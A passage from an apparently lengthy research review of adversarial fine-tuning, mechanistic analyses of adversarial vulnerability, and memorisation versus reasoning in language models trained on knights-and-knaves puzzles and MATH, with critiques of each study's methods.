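Each cell below shows the percentage for ordinary fine-tuning, then for adversarial fine-tuning. Pronoun agreement covers sentence pairs in which a word such as "themselves" must match an earlier noun.

| Fine-tuning task | Held-out texts | Words shuffled | Pronoun agreement | Dependency parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries) | 99.4 / 99.3 | 94.6 / 94.0 | 95.1 / 93.5 | 74.9 / 76.4 |
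| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 96.8 / 96.5 | 81.2 / 72.6 | 73.7 / 89.4 | 72.7 / 74.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.3 / 93.7 | 90.2 / 88.6 | 65.0 / 90.7 | 69.7 / 74.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.1 / 86.9 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 90.0 | 66.6 / 74.2 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 95.3% on pronoun agreement and 79.3% on parsing. Adversarial fine-tuning mostly made these scores fall less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and seldom raised them above their original level. The largest difference between the two methods was 25.7 points, on pronoun agreement after fine-tuning on AG News. The paper's claim of an advantage of up to 38% expresses this difference as a relative increase.

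The adversarially fine-tuned models also stayed closer to the original language model. Ebrahimi and colleagues hid one word at a time and compared each model's predictions for it with those of the original BERT. On all four tasks, the predictions moved further from BERT's as fine-tuning went on, but they moved less in models trained with the 20-step attack.

Ordinary fine-tuning did most of its damage in the last layers. Parsing worked best at the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, where the adversarially fine-tuned models were ahead of the ordinarily fine-tuned ones by at least one point. At the last layer, the gap for film reviews was 7.6 points.

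To find out what had changed there, they used gradients to measure how strongly each word affects the representation of every other word, and built a tree from the strongest influences. In the ordinarily fine-tuned model, one word of a film review, such as "stunning", often linked directly to all the others. The adversarially fine-tuned model gave deeper trees, with two or three levels in the examples they show. They also replaced a layer's representation of a sentence with a version that kept only one or two independent directions. This lowered accuracy more in the adversarially fine-tuned models, which suggests that their representations varied more from word to word.

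These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning encourages BERT to rely on a few telling words (the keyword shortcut), and that perturbation training counteracts this. They do not show how much either model memorised, because Ebrahimi and colleagues did not compare training texts with held-out ones.

### Does preserved syntax explain the gain?

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that partly preserving BERT's syntactic abilities is the key to the success of adversarial training. But adversarial training had almost no success in their own experiment, where the models trained with the 20-step attack were slightly less accurate on all four tasks. They cite gains from other experiments, including the one-point gain on GLUE that Zhu and colleagues reported for FreeLB, but they did not measure the syntactic abilities of those models.

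The size of the syntactic advantage is also uncertain. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the attack size using the same collection of sentence pairs behind the table's pronoun-agreement scores, which favours the adversarially fine-tuned models on those scores. On a second collection, the advantage in pronoun agreement after fine-tuning on AG News was only 3.1 points. They fine-tuned each model only once, so we do not know how much these scores vary between runs.

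The parsing results lack a control task. Ebrahimi and colleagues varied the complexity of the probe, and the adversarially fine-tuned models did better every time, so the result does not depend on one choice of probe. But if "stunning" dominates the representation of every word in a sentence, the other words become harder to recognise. A probe would then parse the sentence less well, even if the representations had lost information about the words' identity rather than their grammar.

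The sentence-pair test has a different weakness. It passes the activations through BERT's word-prediction layer, which fine-tuning for classification does not train. If the last layer's activations have drifted from those the word-prediction layer was trained on, the score falls, even when the grammatical information is still present in another form. The sentence-pair test and the measure of closeness to the original BERT may therefore partly measure the same thing.

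A simpler explanation is that perturbation training makes BERT change less during fine-tuning, so it keeps its knowledge of syntax along with much else. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect similar benefits from other methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

To show causation, researchers would first need a task where grammar determines the answer and adversarial fine-tuning raises accuracy on examples from another source. HANS, a challenge set that tests whether models rely on words shared between two sentences, is a candidate. Researchers would then choose the attack size on separate data, repeat the training several times, and train a comparison model without adversarial examples, using a simple penalty to keep it as close to the original BERT as the adversarially trained model is. If the comparison model's accuracy rose as much, the adversarial search would be unnecessary.

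They would then have to intervene on the syntax itself. One way is to delete the directions that the parsing probe uses in the adversarially fine-tuned model's activations, and see whether the gain disappears. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of any drop comes from deleting directions in general.

### Vision transformers fine-tuned on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) start from a clear gain. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images altered with either blur, which they class as a low-frequency corruption, or random noise, which they class as a high-frequency one. They call this adversarial training, but it is closer to training on adversarial data from a template than to perturbation training.

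The original model classified 64.9% of 1,000 new blurred pictures correctly. Fine-tuning on light blur raised this to 72.5%, and fine-tuning on the heaviest blur raised it to 75.3%. The original model ranked the correct class among its ten most likely answers for 90.3% of the pictures, and fine-tuning on heavy blur raised this only to 95.4%. Much of the gain therefore came from moving the correct class from elsewhere in the top ten to first place.

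Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noisy pictures, and vice versa. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also stayed about the same. The gain on new blurred pictures rules out memorisation as the whole explanation, but the lack of transfer does not show that the models learned a shortcut. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds false detail, so learning to handle one may be a real skill that does not help with the other. Testing on another kind of blur would help to tell a shortcut from a narrow skill, and Gao and colleagues suggest testing transfer within a family of corruptions as future work.

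Applying the final classifier to the intermediate layers showed that the fine-tuned models reached the correct class at an earlier layer than the original model, and did better than it in the middle to late layers. This shows roughly where the improvement occurs, but not what causes it.

Their analysis of attention is less informative. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention evenly over the patches of a picture and low when it concentrates on a few. Fine-tuning on blur changed the entropy, but they contradict themselves about whether attention became more or less concentrated. They describe the original model's attention to blurred pictures as possibly more concentrated, then suggest that fine-tuning helps the model to concentrate. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that attention is more widely spread in an adversarially trained vision transformer than in an ordinary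 one. However, that model detects anomalies and was trained against attacks found by search, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning on blur affects attention.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the next-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or a wheel. In both the original and the fine-tuned model, they compared the features of a picture with those of its blurred version. The similarity was almost the same in the two models. It should have been higher in the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning had taught it to recognise pictures despite the blur.

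They conclude that the gain may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents. This is plausible but not firmly established. They compared features patch by patch, but the classifier reads a separate token that summarises the whole picture, so they could have missed a change in that token. A few features that distinguish similar classes can also change while average similarity stays the same.

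### Locating the components that an attack exploits

Unlike these comparisons, activation patching intervenes on the model. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies the output of one component from the second run into the first, and measures how much the answer changes. A large change means the component matters to how the model responds to the difference between the inputs.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this to GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was to complete a three-letter acronym. After "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", for example, the model should produce "O". Their analysis had four steps:

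1. They replaced the third word with another one, ran the model again, and copied the output of one head at a time into the original run. Patching three heads, numbered 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 by layer and position, had the most effect. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.
2. They used gradients to search for third words that led the model to a wrong letter, and collected 1,000 such prompts. Words beginning with A were about six times as common in these prompts as in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times.
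3. They calculated how much each head contributed to the error. If $h$ is a head's output and $W_U[k]$ is the column of the model's output matrix for token $k$, the head adds $W_U[k]\cdot h$ to the score of that token. On the prompts with A, all three heads favoured wrong letters over the right one, and head 10.10 did so by far the most.
4. They repeated the calculation for every capital letter and found that head 10.10 favoured Q, for words with S as well as A.

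García-Carrasco and colleagues used patching to find the heads that do the task, then calculated contributions to identify the weak one, but they did not repair it.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, intervened on vulnerable attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Switching off a single head restored the right answer on up to 70% of adversarial examples. Part of this recovery may come from the data. In the set with the largest recovery, fewer than 8% of the attacked comments were toxic, and the head mainly detects toxicity. Without it, the classifier labels more comments harmless, which is usually correct in that set. The paper compares this remedy with adversarial training only by accuracy, which cannot show whether the same heads remain vulnerable after the training.

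No one seems to have published a study that locates a transformer's vulnerable heads before and after adversarial training. The nearest comparison is in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), which examines a small network without attention that does modular addition. Training this network with a method that certifies resistance to small perturbations raised its accuracy under one size of attack from 0% to 85%, but larger attacks still defeated it by disrupting the same part of its calculation.

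Two papers track transformer components through other kinds of training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares language models before and after post-training and finds that heads which attend to a suggested answer already exist in the earlier model, but its only evidence is attention, and it does not patch single heads. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) combines patching with switching heads off at successive points in training. It measures each head's effect on examples where a shortcut works and on those where it fails, which is close to what a study of adversarial training would need.

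Patching needs controls, just as probes do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. The first copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, to show how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the suspected group.

With such controls, a researcher could fine-tune GPT-2 on some of the acronyms it gets wrong and repeat the analysis on new words beginning with A. If head 10.10 no longer favoured Q on those words, the training would have repaired the weak component. If the head changed only on the training words, memorisation would be the better explanation. Head 10.10 might also go on favouring Q while another component outweighed it. Accuracy would then look the same as after a repair, but an attack on the other component could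 bring the error back.

### Adversarial training and superposition

Another line of research concerns how a model arranges its features. A layer with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features as directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

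An attacker can exploit this. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the overlap between feature $i$ and the feature the attacker wants to change, and $\delta_i$ the amount by which the attacker raises feature $i$. The target then changes by

$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5, although each change adds only 0.01.

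Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In these networks, one can calculate the number of features represented per dimension. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely the features were active, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given rarity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than those trained only on ordinary inputs. In the pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half as much interference as the ordinary one.

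The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features also matters.

Nobody can count the features of a realistic network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network, as expected if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause, but if adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions, an autoencoder could reconstruct them more easily however much the features overlap.

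Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues support part of this account. In their small classifiers, 1,000 attacks all failed once the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes at right angles. They also forced the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through a narrow layer at the end of a vision transformer. The narrower the layer, the more accuracy the model lost under attack, relative to its ordinary accuracy. But they built this superposition into the transformer, and did not train the model adversarially. Their modular addition network was vulnerable even though its features were at right angles, so superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

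This evidence bears on robustness and only indirectly on memorisation. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues compared accuracy on training examples with accuracy on new ones. Superposition and memorisation could be linked, because superposition lets a network represent more, and a network with less of it might have less capacity to store individual examples. But under perturbation training with TRADES, Dong and colleagues' network memorised random labels for nearly all its training pictures, so any such loss of capacity did not prevent memorisation there. To test for a link, researchers would have to measure superposition and memorisation in the same networks, before and after adversarial training.

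## Language models fine-tuned on knights-and-knaves puzzles

The rule behind a logic puzzle is fully known, and a short program can apply it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned two language models on knights-and-knaves puzzles and ran a series of tests on them. The fine-tuning was ordinary rather than adversarial, because a program generated the puzzles without regard to what the models got wrong. The same tests would work on an adversarially trained model.

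### The puzzle and its altered versions

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each person makes a statement, and the solver works out who is a knight and who is a knave. In one puzzle, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight".

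Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is also a knave, his statement is true, and if he is a knight, it is false. Both cases are impossible because knaves always lie and knights always tell the truth. Oliver must therefore be a knight, so his statement is true and Jacob is a knave. Jacob's statement is then false, which is consistent with his being a knave.

In general, let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be that person's statement. A solution for $N$ people is a choice of roles that makes this formula true:

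$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1)\wedge(B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

A program can check all $2^N$ choices. Xie and colleagues could therefore generate large numbers of puzzles, keep those with exactly one solution, and compute the new answer whenever they altered a puzzle.

Some of their alterations change the logic. The program replaces one person's statement, or a single claim within it, and searches for a version with a different answer. Others change only the wording, by renaming the people, reordering their statements or giving the roles other names, such as "saint" and "sinner". Another swaps the two roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie.

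| Version | Oliver says | Jacob says | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight | Oliver knight, Jacob knave |
| One claim changed | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | As in the original | Both knights |
| Whole statement changed | If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight | As in the original | Both knights |
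| Roles swapped | Oliver is a knave and Jacob is a knight | Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knave | Oliver knave, Jacob knight |

The puzzles have two to eight people. For each size, Xie and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles for training and 100 for testing, except that they trained on only 200 two-person puzzles because so few combinations exist. They fine-tuned separate copies of two models for each size: Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They trained GPT-4o-mini for five passes through the puzzles and Llama3-8B usually for 50.

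Some copies were trained only on questions and answers. Others were also trained on reasoning steps written by a program, which assumes one person is a knight, looks for a contradiction and backtracks if it finds one. An answer counts as correct only if every role is right, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time with two people and 0.4% with eight. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of the two-person puzzles and 1% of the eight-person ones.

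### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues reason that a student who has learned answers by heart will do well on familiar problems and badly on slightly different ones. Their score, LiMem (short for "local inconsistency-based memorisation"), combines the two. For a model $f$ and a set of puzzles $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathrm{LiMem}(f;\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{Acc}(f;\mathcal{D})\cdot\bigl(1-\mathrm{CR}(f;\mathcal{D})\bigr)$$

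where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy and $\mathrm{CR}$, the consistency ratio, is the share of solved puzzles that it still solves after an alteration.

Suppose a model solves 950 of its 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 450 of those 950 after one statement in each has changed. Its accuracy is 0.95 and its consistency ratio is 450/950, or about 0.47. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 450/950) = 0.50, which is the share of all 1,000 puzzles that the model solves in the original version but not in the altered one.

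A low LiMem score is weak evidence against memorisation unless accuracy is high, because a model that solves no puzzles scores zero. Unlike Feldman's measure, LiMem requires no retraining, but it requires a way to alter puzzles without making them harder.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. It was higher for larger puzzles than for smaller ones, and generally higher for Llama than for GPT-4o-mini.

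Changing a statement in the puzzle raised the score more than rewording it did. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand language well enough to solve the same puzzle in other words. But rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so a model could also succeed by recognising the original puzzle and recalling who the liars were. Changing a statement is a stricter test because it makes the memorised answer wrong.

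Both models failed almost completely when the roles were swapped. Llama's score was about 0.8, so it had solved at least 80% of the original puzzles and then failed nearly all of those when swapped. Xie and colleagues suspect a built-in association between knights and honesty. Fine-tuning may have strengthened it, because every training puzzle defines knights as truthful, so a model can ignore the definition and still answer correctly. In the example above, no choice of roles fits the swapped statements if the model ignores the definition. Researchers could separate the two causes by inventing neutral role names and varying which role tells the truth. In either case the model has not memorised particular puzzles, but LiMem counts every one of these failures as memorisation.

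### Fragile reasoning and the score on unseen puzzles

Careless reasoning also lowers the consistency ratio. A model may work out one puzzle correctly and make a mistake on the next, or it may have guessed the first answer. A researcher can measure this effect by computing the same score on puzzles the model has never seen.

Suppose the model in the earlier example solves 600 of 1,000 new puzzles, and still solves 420 of those after they are changed. It scores 0.18 on the new puzzles, although it cannot have memorised any of them. If it could also solve 600 of the training puzzles by reasoning, just as unreliably, then 0.18 of its training score of 0.50 would come from fragile reasoning and the other 0.32 from memorisation. Feldman's average score, which equals training accuracy minus accuracy on new puzzles, would be 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the two estimates roughly agree.

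Xie and colleagues report the consistency ratio for both training and unseen puzzles in an appendix. In puzzles with five or eight people, the models were generally more consistent on the unseen puzzles they solved than on the training ones they solved. Fragile reasoning should affect both, so this difference is good evidence of memorisation. In puzzles with three people, the two ratios were about the same, so a high score there is weak evidence of memorisation.

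The comparison is imperfect because the unseen puzzles that a model solves are probably the easier ones, whereas a model that has memorised its training set solves the hard puzzles in it as well as the easy ones. Comparing accuracy on altered training puzzles with accuracy on all new puzzles of the same size would avoid this selection bias.

### Why memorisation and accuracy on new puzzles rose together

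The models' memorisation scores and their accuracy on new puzzles both rose as fine-tuning went on. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models learn to reason while they memorise.

The memorisation score can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. Suppose that early in training a model solves 400 of its 1,000 training puzzles, and only 80 of those after they are altered. It fails on 80% of the puzzles it had solved, and its score is 0.32. Later it solves 950, and 450 of those after they are altered. The failure rate has dropped to 53%, but the score has risen to 0.50. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in both models, whose scores rose during training because they solved more of the original puzzles.

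Both measures could increase with the amount of training, so their rise does not establish that memorising helps a model to reason. A researcher could test this by suppressing memorisation during fine-tuning, for example with a penalty on large parameters, and checking whether accuracy on new puzzles falls. In *To grok or not to grok*, networks trained with such a penalty gave the true labels even for mislabelled training examples, so at least on simple arithmetic, their use of the rule did not depend on the memorised exceptions.

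### Transfer between puzzle sizes

Models fine-tuned on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved on puzzles with more or fewer people too, even though stored answers to five-person puzzles are useless on a three-person puzzle. The gains were biggest on puzzles with up to six people.

Xie and colleagues then increased the number of eight-person training puzzles to 10,000. GPT-4o-mini, trained only on the answers, solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles. Near copies in the training data cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because there are about $10^{24}$ different eight-person puzzles and 10,000 examples cover almost none of them. BERT's training examples, by contrast, probably covered nearly every number comparison within their range. With only 100 test puzzles per size, the 52% figure could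 easily be off by ten points, but it is still far above guessing.

Transfer between puzzle sizes does not show that a model has a general method. Jacob's statement in the example has the form "X is a knight if and only if I am a knight". X must be a knight whenever someone says this, whatever anyone else says. A model that had learned a few such patterns could work out some of the roles in a puzzle of any size and guess the rest. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models had learned rules that solve only some puzzles, which might explain why none reached 100% on new ones. Each statement in their puzzles joins at most two simple claims. Many such patterns would fail on longer statements, but the method that solves the puzzle would stay the same.

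One failure suggests that even a model trained on reasoning steps can learn something narrower than the general method for solving these puzzles. After training with steps on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did poorly on two-person puzzles. In one of these, Logan says he is a knight, and Olivia says if she is a knight, then so is Logan. The model correctly assumed that both were knights and found no contradiction, which solves the puzzle. It then kept repeating that there was no contradiction and never gave an answer.

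In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found stronger transfer with a different training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right. They trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
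|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| After training | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |

The model had never trained on puzzles with two or eight people. Its accuracy fell by 13 points between seven people and eight, but it also fell by 11 between six and seven, within the training range. The model seems to have had trouble with larger puzzles rather than with unfamiliar sizes. Some larger models need no training on these puzzles, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 83% of the eight-person puzzles in the same comparison.

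### Probing for true and false claims

Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside the Llama models trained only on answers. For each puzzle size, they gave the models 200 true and 200 false claims, each a puzzle followed by a conclusion such as "Oliver is a knight". They then trained a linear probe for each layer to tell the true claims from the false ones.

The probe was almost perfect around the 14th and 15th layers, while in the original Llama its accuracy was usually below 90%. For puzzles with more people, the probe's accuracy passed 85% only at later layers, as expected if the model needs more computation steps for larger puzzles.

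These accuracies come from the same 400 claims the probe was trained on. Llama represents each claim with several thousand numbers, which is enough for a linear classifier to separate 400 claims even if they were labelled at random. A control task with random labels would show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own memorisation. Comparing the fine-tuned Llama with the original is more informative, because the probe had the same opportunity to memorise in both. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning on answers alone made the truth of a claim easier to read from the model's activations. Xie and colleagues did not alter those activations, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information when it answers.

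### Training on wrong answers

In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong. For each puzzle, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them. If a model still improves on new puzzles after this training, the stored answers cannot explain the improvement, because they are wrong.

Llama gradually improved on new puzzles over many passes through the training data. GPT-4o-mini, after training on five-person puzzles with wrong answers, got no better at them and got worse at puzzles with fewer people. It improved only when half or fewer of the answers were wrong.

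Xie and colleagues suggest that models can learn from the roles that remain correct in a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation well. In a five-person puzzle, the procedure reverses three roles on average, leaving only 40% correct, so the labels mislead the model more often than not. If half the puzzles keep their correct answers, the share of correct roles rises to 70%.

Llama's improvement is harder to explain this way, because Llama's labels were also wrong more often than right. Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than the logic. Without fine-tuning, and with no example in the prompt, Llama solved almost no three-person puzzles, although guessing would solve one in eight. A model that only learned to assign each person a role would therefore score higher. Xie and colleagues put one solved puzzle in the prompt for this test, which should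 have reduced the effect but may not have removed it. Drawing every role at random, as Zhang and colleagues did with image labels, would be a cleaner control. The labels would then carry no information about the logic, and any remaining gain would show how much comes from learning the format.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that language models memorise wrong labels by building on their existing reasoning mechanisms rather than overriding them. Wrong labels might therefore do less harm than one would expect, which could explain why Llama kept whatever ability it had, though not why it improved.

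Errors in the reasoning steps did less harm than errors in the answers. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on solutions with one step replaced by a step from a different puzzle, and on solutions with all the steps shuffled, keeping the final answers correct. In both cases accuracy on new puzzles rose during training, but more slowly and by less than with intact solutions. Shuffling the steps did more harm than a single wrong step. The model evidently learned from the order of the steps as well as from the answers.

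### Predicting which puzzles a model has memorised

Xie and colleagues also applied LiMem to individual puzzles. They took the training puzzles that a model had solved and labelled each one "reasoning" if the model also solved an altered version and "memorisation" if it did not. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label and tested it on a held-out fifth of the puzzles.

The figures below are for three-person puzzles with one claim changed. Each is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen puzzle of one kind above a randomly chosen puzzle of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

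| Model | Information given to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on answers | Text | 0.629 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained with reasoning steps | Text | 0.787 |
| Llama, trained on answers | Text | 0.627 |
| Llama, trained on answers | Activations, best layer | 0.70 |

The text here could include the puzzle, the program's reasoning steps and the model's own response. The text's length was among the more useful predictors. Llama's activations predicted the label better after fine-tuning than before. Xie and colleagues infer from this that the choice between memory and reasoning probably arises during fine-tuning.

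But the classifier may be predicting difficulty. A puzzle that takes more steps to solve has a longer solution, and a model that reasons unreliably is more likely to fail on an altered version of it. The label "memorisation" would then be wrong, for the same reason that LiMem can be too high. Three-person puzzles are also a poor choice for this test, because at that size the models were about as consistent on unseen puzzles as on training puzzles. Running the classifier on unseen puzzles would help test whether it is predicting difficulty. If it could predict equally well which of those a model solves consistently, it would be detecting something other than memory.

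### Later results on puzzles and mathematics

In the published version of their paper (2025), Xie and colleagues added zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues, for example, who lives in which house. The models again memorised heavily and also improved on new puzzles. This extends the result to a second kind of logic puzzle, but the same team obtained it using the same score.

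*Logic-RL* reports a partial counterexample. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the model's own correct solutions, using the shortest one for each puzzle. The memorisation score rose quickly, but accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. This may reflect the training data more than the model. Solutions that a model can already produce contain little that is new to it, and these were probably solutions to the easier puzzles, since the original Qwen2.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles on average. Still, the experiment shows that memorisation and accuracy on new puzzles need not rise at similar rates.

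They can even move in opposite directions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, put the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems with solutions, into the pretraining data of small language models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Accuracy on the test set jumped to nearly its maximum when the data contained about 100 copies of it. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less.

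These models had memorised text and learned almost no mathematics. They did as badly on reworded problems as on problems with new numbers, whereas the models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles did much better on reworded puzzles than on puzzles with changed statements. Comparing performance on the two kinds of change therefore helps to distinguish a model that has stored a text's wording from one that has stored its meaning or can work it out.

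Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set became worse at predicting the test solutions, but predictions on problems with changed numbers improved in 14 of 17 cases. The models were forgetting the stored solutions while getting better at the task, which looked like a decline on the original test set.

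Few mathematics benchmarks come with a program that can alter any problem without changing its difficulty, so researchers have to choose what to change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that changing the numbers is an effective test for memorisation, but objects that it also changes the problem's mathematical constraints. The benchmark instead alters only the text, which preserves the constraints but also leaves the original answer correct, so a model could still answer from memory.

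*MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes to a problem, which leave the original solution steps valid, from hard changes, which do not. A model that has memorised a method can solve problems with simple changes and fail on those with hard ones. But hard changes also require more skill, so a lower score on them is not necessarily due to memorisation. *ReverseMath* (2026) keeps the situation and changes what the solver has to find. For example, if the original problem gives a car's speed and travel time and asks for the distance, the new one could give the distance and ask for the time. Memorising the original answer then doesn't help, though the reversed problem may be harder or easier.

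*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured how well four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters recalled the text of benchmark problems. Their contamination scores on MATH ranged from 26.3% to 70.8%, compared with 14.8% for an older reference model. All four scored 0% on a version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in which operators such as plus and minus were redefined. The paper treats this as further evidence that the models had memorised the original text. However, a model cannot recite text it has never seen, whether or not it can solve the problem, so the 0% scores are evidence about recall only.

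A model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which counting correct answers does not detect. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people and had a GPT model judge whether their reasoning was sound. On puzzles of every size from two to eight people, its training method produced sound reasoning more often than rewarding right answers alone did, but answer accuracy was about the same. Some of the comparison model's right answers must therefore have rested on faulty steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, look for memorisation within the reasoning. They give each token a memorisation score and report that these scores help to predict which tokens are wrong in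 a faulty step. Scoring tokens is more precise than labelling a whole puzzle as memorised, since a model may reason through most of a solution but repeat a familiar phrase at one point.

Other findings give less support to the view that models learn to reason. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested language models on chess positions that varied in how closely they resembled known games. Without reasoning steps, the models' play fell to the level of random moves where there were few relevant earlier examples. GPT-4o-mini's 52% on new eight-person puzzles is far above chance, but those puzzles came from the same generator as its training data, so relevant examples were plentiful. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) report disappointing results from fine-tuned models even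 on problems that take at most three inference steps, which are too simple for a test problem to differ fundamentally from the training problems.

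## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The Qwen2.5 model that learned knights-and-knaves puzzles by reinforcement learning did well on puzzle sizes absent from its training, so the training method may affect how much a model memorises. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a reference solution for every question, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own right answers. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$, let $y^*$ be the reference solution, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. The two methods then solve

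$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]$$

Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning gives the model a particular solution to memorise. A model can still memorise under reinforcement learning, because training on the same question many times can teach it to repeat one rewarded answer.

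### A card game and a navigation task with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) directly compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and pictures, some supervised fine-tuning. From that starting point, they trained the model further by each method, using equal computation.

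In the card game, the model receives four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Each prompt states the rule for face cards: jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule the king is worth 13, so the model needs another formula, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

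In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along city streets, one action at a time. It gives its turns as compass directions ("north", "southeast") in training and as relative directions ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a picture version. The table shows the percentage of card puzzles solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rules.

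| Task | Starting point | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
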